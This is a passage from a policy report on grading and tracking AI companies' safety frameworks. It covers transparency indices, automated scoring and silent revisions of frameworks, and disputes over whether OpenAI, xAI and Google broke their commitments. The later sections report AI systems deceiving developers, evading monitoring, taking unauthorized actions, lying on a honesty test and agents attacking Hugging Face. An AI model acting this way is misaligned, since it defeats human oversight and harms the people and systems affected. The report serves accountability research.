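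The grades for safety frameworks can't replace a record of which companies have published one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, although the institute lists neither as having published a framework. xAI has published one and got a D, one step higher. Someone who assumed that any grade above an F meant a company had published a framework would be wrong about two of the nine companies.

Existential safety is the weakest domain. The institute's summary is slightly inconsistent about the grades, giving C- as the upper limit in its text but D+ as the best grade in its table. The reviewers also penalize conduct that disclosure laws don't cover, such as companies' growing work for the military. They criticize four leading companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause development, the main subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An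 overall grade can therefore fall even if a company's published documents become more complete. The scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

These grades rank some leading companies quite differently:

| Company | 65-criteria assessment | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
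|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st of 12) | 46 of 100 (4th of 13) | C+ (1st of 9) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 35 of 100 (7th) | C (2nd) |
| Google | 20% (5th) | 41 of 100 (5th) | C (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (joint 8th) | 14 of 100 (joint last) | F (7th) |

OpenAI scores well above Google on the commitments in its framework but below it on disclosure about its models and business. Both results could be right. An average of the three columns would have no clear meaning, so a tracker should show them separately and explain what each covers.

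### Scoring with language models

Grading by hand is slow. Wan and colleagues needed a year to complete their 2025 edition, while companies now release models every few weeks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes an automated alternative that scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

For each item on a checklist, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), Mamirov and colleagues' software writes search queries and collects passages from public documents. Three language models read the passages separately and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The software takes the majority label for each item and adds up the weighted results. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the total, critical risks such as cyberattacks for 20%, and training data for 15%. The researchers say the checklist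 has 23 items, but their table lists 36, so anyone repeating the exercise would have to find out which they used.

The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour by models. This item is worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200. They also lost 124 of 200 points for information on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety tests.

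Taking a majority vote helps only if the three models make different mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong about 10% of the items (an invented figure) and that their errors are independent. At least two of them would then be wrong together on about 2.8% of items:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is about one item in a list of 36. But all three models read the same search results. If the search misses a system card or returns the card for an older version, all three may give the same wrong label, and their agreement will make it look certain. If they always made the same mistakes, the error rate would stay at 10%, or between three and four of the 36 items. With three possible labels, the three models can also each choose a different one, so the software needs a rule for ties.

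Wan and colleagues compared a similar tool, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, with a human team looking for information about the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found more on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the humans found more on eight. The agent was good at finding facts scattered across many pages, such as usage policies. It was worse on training data and computing power, which usually required a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the team checked everything it found. Newer models would probably make fewer reading mistakes, but they could still miss a document that the search doesn't return.

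Automated scores can also differ widely from human ones. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, among the best developers, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The two teams assessed different xAI models and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the software was wrong. The Atlas gives most weight to safety topics in a model's documentation, while many of the Stanford questions concern data, costs and use. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for a person to check a sample of the results before they are published.

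For a compliance tracker, the safest use of such software is to find documents and suggest labels. An operator can check a "detailed" label in a minute by reading the quoted passage. An "absent" label needs a thorough search by a person, because an error could lead the tracker to accuse a company of leaving out something it had published.

### Companies' objections and the graders' replies

Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted do not appear in the index. Two didn't respond, and the other eight did not take part. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company serving businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The results are fairly convincing evidence against the second objection, since the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Lack of time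 is a better excuse for a small company than for a large one, but Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason.

Wan and colleagues argue that a company can describe its protections against model theft in enough detail for the index with little or no loss of security. They accept that there are difficult trade-offs, and some companies say that disclosure would weaken their security. However, Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both earned the point for this indicator.

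Companies can also object to a grader's view of which risks matter. Cohere's framework excludes loss-of-control, radiological and nuclear risks because Cohere considers the research on them immature. Stelling and colleagues scored its justification for the exclusion at 10%, because they expect a company to cite scientific literature, its own threat analysis or validation by named experts. A grader who shared Cohere's doubts about the research might have scored it higher.

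A more general objection is that companies may do more in private than they promise in public. Stelling and colleagues accept this and add that companies may also do less. They argue that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is still a fair judgment of the document. This seems right for a framework meant to let outsiders hold a company to account. It is less convincing for one that a company wrote mainly to guide its own staff, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible wording may suit that purpose.

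The hardest disagreement is over firm commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors have weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore let a company consider its competitors' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then fall across the industry, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. They suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate, which a grade can't provide.

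SB 53 makes firm commitments even riskier because California can enforce them with fines. A developer that replaces "we may pause" with "we will pause" gets a higher score from Stelling and colleagues but also takes on this legal risk. They reply that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. Still, a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and anyone tracking scores over time should expect some companies to choose it.

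### Why a grade is not a legal finding

These grades don't establish whether a company has complied with the law, because the graders chose their own criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on whether they disclose the cost of building a model, the water used in training and a chart of the teams involved. SB 53 doesn't require any of these in a transparency report, so a developer could score zero on all three and still meet its legal duty. A framework can likewise lose marks for lacking a dedicated risk officer or a numerical limit on acceptable risk, even if it addresses every topic the statute lists.

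A developer can also score highly and still break the law. If it published an excellent report three days after deploying its model, it would get full marks for the contents but would have missed California's deadline. OpenAI came second in both the 65-criteria assessment and the AI Safety Index, and the Midas Project accuses it of breaking SB 53. Even if a court agreed, the grades wouldn't have been wrong, because neither measures whether a system card contains the assessments that the company's own framework requires.

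A company can score well for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI got 75% for its commitment to report publicly on risks, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. But Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results.

Graders could assess compliance more directly by starting from the statute. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, and suggest that future work could match the two. For SB 53, a dashboard operator could check whether a framework addresses each of the ten topics the law requires, and quote the relevant passages. Readers would learn little about the framework's quality, and lawyers could still argue over whether two vague sentences "address" a topic. But the checks would follow the law's own list, and the dashboard could show them next to the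 independent grades while keeping the two separate.

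## Tracking how published commitments change

A grade applies to one version of a framework, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change these documents. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, arguing mainly that it would fall behind its competitors if it slowed down alone, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. A tracker that stored only the current text would omit the earlier, broader promise.

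The old text also matters because whether a company kept its word depends on the version in force at the time. For example, an operator can't fault OpenAI's February release of GPT-5.3-Codex for lacking the risk tiers in a framework from late May. Each version needs its own row, with start and end dates.

Companies sometimes delete a commitment without replacing it. Anthropic removed from its transparency hub several voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks (OODA Loop, *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). The Midas Project noticed the removal because it had been monitoring the page.

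### Capturing and comparing documents

The Midas Project's public dashboard, Watchtower, logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and lists alleged breaches. Model Republic links to longer Watchtower analyses of the most important cases, such as Anthropic's change to its pause commitment. This format helps readers understand what an edit means. It is less useful for comparing companies because, as Zhu points out, Watchtower has no defined measure of how much a company left unannounced and no published test of whether two people would log the same edits.

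Open Terms Archive tracks changes more mechanically, using software that saves copies of companies' terms and policies twice a day, so it can usually date an edit to within about 12 hours. Its current collection on generative AI began on 11 November 2025 and covers 56 documents from 12 services. An earlier collection covered 141 documents from 48 services between September 2023 and December 2025. Sciences Po Law School's clinic started it to study how well AI services complied with draft laws as the drafts changed. Both collections cover the terms of AI services, so the operator of a compliance tracker would have to check whether they include the safety frameworks and add any that are missing.

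Frequent copies also make it possible to check whether a company announced a change. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) examined 14 policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the second half of 2025. LinkedIn had changed its US privacy policy on using data to train AI without announcing it anywhere, even in the policy itself. The researchers chose the examples to build a classification, so the study can't show how common such changes are. Sorting changes by hand can also introduce errors. The study lists one YouTube update under "30 days or more" of notice, although the two dates it gives are 15 days apart.

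Versions from before a tracker existed usually come from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu took 14 files from it. The Archive copies pages at irregular intervals, so its first copy of a document shows only that the company had published it by that date. Zhu therefore checked the companies' own version histories and announcements first, and never assumed that a version existed just because the numbering had a gap.

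An operator who has saved a file can use a hash to check whether it has changed later. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents, and adding even one comma produces a different string. If two people's files have the same hash, they can be confident that the files are identical. A different hash is harder to interpret because the change may be trivial. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks policy changes, recorded different hashes for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 7 and 9 September 2026. OpenAI had removed a title header and rearranged some links to related content, but had not changed the framework. Hashing the framework's PDF instead of the web page would avoid such false alarms.

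The operator compares the two texts with software that produces a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. A redline can reveal edits made without a new version number. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also labelled version 1.1. The new text deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. It also changed the condition for withholding a model. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. The other eight contained only minor edits, such as corrected spellings and links.

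### How Zhu measured silent revision

Comparing versions of a framework shows what a company changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much of that a reader would learn from the company's own explanation. The study collected 43 framework files from the 12 developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, including the nine replacements and three Korean-language texts from Naver. The collection also confirms that Microsoft published a revised framework in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

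Seven of the 12 developers had published more than one version, which gives 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs in the main analysis. Anthropic had published redlines showing every edit for five of the remaining seven pairs.

Zhu traced individual commitments, defined as any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however firmly or loosely. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. New commitments counted as additions. This produced 710 traced commitments.

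A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force isn't. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and gave the change one of three codes.

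| Code | What someone would learn from the company's account alone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta wrote that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Something changed on this subject, but not how | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework; it had gone from a discussion every six months to at least one every twelve |
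| Silent | Nothing about the change | Anthropic's 2024 revision replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |

The last example shows why the intermediate versions matter. The 2026 argument over Anthropic's pause commitment was about version 3.0, but by Zhu's reading, the company had already softened part of the commitment 16 months earlier without announcing the change.

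The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. Since a partial announcement can reasonably count either way, Zhu calculates two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The gap between the two rates is the share of changes that the company partly announced.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

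OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, replacing a beta version from December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The new framework came with a 12-item changelog. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI had announced 18, partly announced 14, and not announced 10.

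strict rate = (14 + 10) / 42 = 24/42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10/42 = 24%

OpenAI announced some unflattering changes in its changelog, including that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. But none of the changelog's 12 items covers a change to outside access. In the beta version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The second version keeps only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

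Careful readers can find such gaps without a formal method. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who complained a day after the release that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler was happy overall to see an update but thought OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu's closest match to this complaint is a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), missing from the changelog, which says that a fine-tuned version of a less dangerous model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi also warned that the changelog was incomplete. Zhu's method adds a denominator, so readers can compare one revision with another.

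### Results for eight revisions

Eight of the 12 traced revisions came with an account from the company:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
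| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Someone who read only the companies' explanations would get a full account of about a third of the changes, learn only the subject of another third, and miss the rest.

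These totals exclude xAI, which has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions. xAI made 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. A tracker should show "no account" as a separate result, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by explaining nothing.

The totals also leave out the revisions for which Anthropic published redlines, which makes the industry look worse. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. If the other four redlined revisions each had about as many material changes, including all five revisions would lower the strict rate to about 60%.

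Across all 12 traced revisions, including xAI's, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out. Zhu counts a change as a weakening if it makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% share of weakenings doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. It excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including these additions in the denominator lowers the share to 48%. Neither figure measures a framework's strength, because dropping one promise to pause could matter more than adding a dozen promises to hold meetings.

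A developer can also have a defensible reason to weaken a commitment. Model Republic reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but if he is right that it existed, looser rules could produce more honest risk assessments. That is a reason to explain such a change openly, as Anthropic did at length.

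Companies are less open about changes that weaken their commitments. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, although four of those seven contained only two to four strengthenings each. By the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. When companies weakened a commitment, they were therefore about as likely to mention its subject as when they strengthened one, but less likely to make clear which way it had changed.

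Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, for example, changed a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the new version has "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new wording gives neither a number nor a period for comparison. Removing "e.g. 2x" may not be a material change under Zhu's rules, which don't normally count a change of illustration, but removing the dates makes the threshold vaguer by itself. Google DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". This edit may matter more than the missing number, because a model apparently no longer reaches the threshold just by being capable of such acceleration.

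Longer explanations were not noticeably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure. One of these silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in six items totaling 358 words, and had the lowest rate of silent changes of the eight by the same measure.

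Zhu argues that listing separate items helps more than writing at length. The strict rate tends to fall as the number of items rises (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation shrinks to −0.13. With only eight revisions, the evidence for lists is at most suggestive. The difference between changelogs (61%) and prose announcements (70%) could also easily be due to chance.

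### How far to trust the rates

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. In three further runs, the same model's codes differed from at least one of Zhu's on 249 commitments, so Zhu reviewed those again and had new instances of the model code them without access to the earlier answers.

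No second person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced a change. On that question they scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The disagreements had little effect on the strict rate in this sample, which was 52% and 55% for the models and 58% for Zhu.

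The lenient rate looks less dependable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed the disputed commitments, mostly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to quote. All the models involved come from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the pooled rates. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a second coding by people, or by another company's model, would be a better test than more runs of Claude. Zhu has published the documents, codes and instructions, so anyone could do this.

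The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a revision makes four material changes and the company announces all but one, the removal of a promise to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The silent revision rate is 1/4, or 25%. A coder who counts that removal as three changes, one for each kind of risk, gets 3/6, or 50%. Zhu tested the effect by grouping changes by section of the framework and counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. An operator who publishes these rates should use the same unit for every company and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences.

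A company that doesn't announce a change may not be trying to hide it. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is that staff write a changelog around the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed. This could easily explain the many partial announcements, but not why weakenings are harder to identify. The second is that organisations publicise what they add more than what they loosen. This fits the pattern better, but it needn't be deliberate, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts. Zhu has no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

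### Anthropic's withdrawn versions

A changelog is much less useful when the earlier texts are unavailable. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, dates from December 2025 and was updated in March, June and July 2026. The July version includes a changelog covering all four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal, and Zhu couldn't retrieve them.

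According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories in March to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. These entries identify the parts that changed, but not whether the tiers became stricter or looser. The person who extracted a PDF from the portal in January may still have the first version, but a public record shouldn't depend on one person having kept a copy. If a tracker had saved the document on each of the four dates, readers could compare the versions in an afternoon and find out.

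This gap is more serious than a missing version of a voluntary policy, because California can fine Anthropic for failing to follow this framework. In a dispute over a model released in April 2026, the relevant text would be the March version, which the Attorney General could presumably obtain from the company but outsiders couldn't.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 and the Code of Practice require companies to explain revisions but not to list every changed commitment. Zhu proposes that both require such a list.

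| | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Material modification of the framework | Any update of the framework | Material change to any commitment |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | None of its own; it would accompany existing duties to publish |
| Recipient | The public | AI Office | The public |
| Explanation | A justification for the modification | A changelog covering how and why the framework changed | A list of every material change and its direction |

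A company could meet the California duty by writing that it had revised its thresholds to reflect new research. That would explain why the document changed, but readers would have to compare the two versions to find out which thresholds had changed. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to say "how" the document changed, although a general description might satisfy this requirement. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, so there should be regular occasions to check for changes.

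Companies are already building these duties into their documents. METR (2025) has drafted a model framework that marks which clauses come from the Code and which from SB 53, with a separate section on updates that has space for a changelog. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing changes. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which is slightly more than SB 53 requires.

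The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards. Zhu takes this as a sign that the duty to justify changes hasn't made them easier to follow, but accepts that eight revisions are too few to establish cause. The comparison is also an imprecise test of the law, because one of the five later documents is Anthropic's voluntary policy and another comes from Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Excluding both changes the later rate only to 66%, so they don't explain the result. Still, no one can know what these companies would have published without the law.

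The proposal would take little work to follow, since a company has both versions after rewriting a document and can produce a redline in minutes. But a redline alone wouldn't be enough, because the proposed duty includes stating the direction of each change. Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but Anthropic's documents don't state the direction for two of the five changes in the redline Zhu traced. A redline can also be hard to use. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping an early promise about its AI Safety Levels. The outlet later added that Anthropic's version history didn't highlight the change, but that the change was discussed in a redline linked from the same page. The best arrangement would probably combine a short list of changes, a redline and a permanent link to the old version.

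Companies would still decide which changes are material, so a company could leave an awkward edit off the list by calling it a clarification. The redline would let outsiders challenge that choice, which is hard to do with only the new text and a justification. A company might also write fewer or vaguer commitments so that it has less to list next time.

The AI Office could calculate the rate for each company without any new law, because it already receives signatories' updates and changelogs. Outsiders can do the same for public frameworks if they have the old text. They will probably have another opportunity soon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) includes a plan to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. Saving and hashing the current version before OpenAI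 replaces it would let outsiders check the company's account of the revision.

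## Checking whether companies follow their own frameworks

A saved copy of a framework also lets outsiders check whether the company did what it promised in that version. SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules and makes breaking them punishable, so an operator has to test different rules for each company. The operator takes one clause from the version in force at the time and separates the conditions that trigger it from the act it requires. The operator then looks for evidence of whether a particular model met the conditions and whether the company carried out the required act. The two disputes with the most public evidence both concern OpenAI.

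### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

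The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. According to the column describing the risk, a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, stop the company from tracking other dangers. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy.

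On the text alone, the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. It takes the list of safeguards as written. The list includes other conditions, such as the scale of internal deployment, so it would be odd to leave out one as important as autonomy. OpenAI's reading carries the autonomy condition over from the column on risk. That reading has some support, because the rows for biological risks and self-improvement require no misalignment safeguards, and the autonomy scenario is probably why the cybersecurity row does. But a reader has to infer the condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, listed the safeguards without it, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI concedes that the wording is ambiguous and has promised to clarify it.

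The facts about the model matter as much as the wording. Suppose that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale and had no adequate misalignment safeguards. The result then depends on two questions:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | Breach | Breach, unless OpenAI had documented the lack of autonomy as its safeguard |
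| OpenAI's reading | Breach | No breach |

The exception comes from another part of the framework, where OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI would have to make this argument in a Safeguards Report submitted to its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) summarizes a report on cyber misuse but none on misalignment. OpenAI also writes in the card that its monitoring of internal use, which isn't in real time, wouldn't be adequate for such a report.

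The case therefore depends on the wording only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such capability, but it admits in the card that it has no robust test for it. Results from Irregular, a security lab that evaluated the model, support OpenAI's claim. The model had an average success rate of 86% on simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage planning. It "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages", according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

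Other results in the card support the Midas Project's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capabilities, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise. The two capabilities overlap, since a model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from end to end. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

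The allegation still assumes that internal deployment was large-scale. OpenAI says it monitors all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but doesn't give the number of users. The allegation also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February, three months before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53. If the earlier framework wasn't binding, OpenAI apparently had no framework in force, which would be a different breach.

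### The risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project's second allegation concerns the newer framework. OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September give no risk tiers. Nolan and Forlini summarize the framework as a promise to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories, but its actual wording is less strict.

In the framework, OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promises to review the tiers for each category before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. It does not expressly promise to publish a model's tier, but it does promise to document its assessment results in the transparency report and to publish details in system cards or "other reporting".

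For the Midas Project to be right, a model's tier must be part of the assessment results that SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarize. For OpenAI to be right, its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework must serve the same purpose. How well they do so varies by category:

| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework | Strength of the allegation |
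|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | "High" and "Critical", worded almost like tiers 2 and 3 | Weak; OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", which readers can convert to tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | "High" and "Critical" for biology and chemistry, worded almost like tiers 2 and 3 | Weak for biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Weak; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and promises little |
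| Loss of control | Three, "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement | Thresholds for self-improvement only | Strong |

OpenAI's main compliance problem concerns loss of control. In its framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates how severe and how probable this harm is. California's SB 53 also counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI has to summarize its assessment. A missing summary for harmful manipulation would matter less under SB 53, because the law doesn't list it as a catastrophic risk.

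A model reaches tier 2 for loss of control if it can do the work of a human expert on long tasks and reliably evade monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI published some relevant evidence in Astra's system card, where it reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions such as unauthorized transactions. It also says its results show the importance of auditing alignment in ways that don't rely on the chain of thought. But being safer than an earlier model doesn't place Astra in any particular tier.

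OpenAI could argue that these tests are the assessment and that it needn't apply tiers it calls exploratory. That is a reasonable defense of the missing labels, since SB 53 requires a summary but no particular format. It is a weaker defense of the missing conclusion, because readers still need OpenAI's estimate of how severe and probable the risk is, and its general statement that it is "confident" in its compliance doesn't include one. The framework mentions the transparency report and the system card separately, so an operator should search OpenAI's website for a separate report before recording the estimate as missing.

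### Other alleged breaches

In July 2026, critics raised a third question about OpenAI, after agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Calvin and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that these models seemed to have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. To check whether OpenAI complied, an operator would need to know when the models crossed the threshold and when OpenAI specified the safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in September gives neither date.

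Comparable allegations against other developers come mainly from Model Republic, the Midas Project's own publication. The clearest allegation concerns xAI. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That holds only if the framework exempts such models, and Model Republic argues that losing control of a coding agent could be more dangerous. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so at most xAI broke a voluntary promise.

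The case against Google is harder to judge. Google's framework promised new evaluations if an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The February 2026 update to Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this gain may come from Deep Think's longer reasoning, but the gain still looks material. If Google ran the additional evaluations it described, it kept this promise, even though outsiders didn't see the results. Only someone with inside access could confirm that it ran them.

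### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether 16 companies were keeping eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images.

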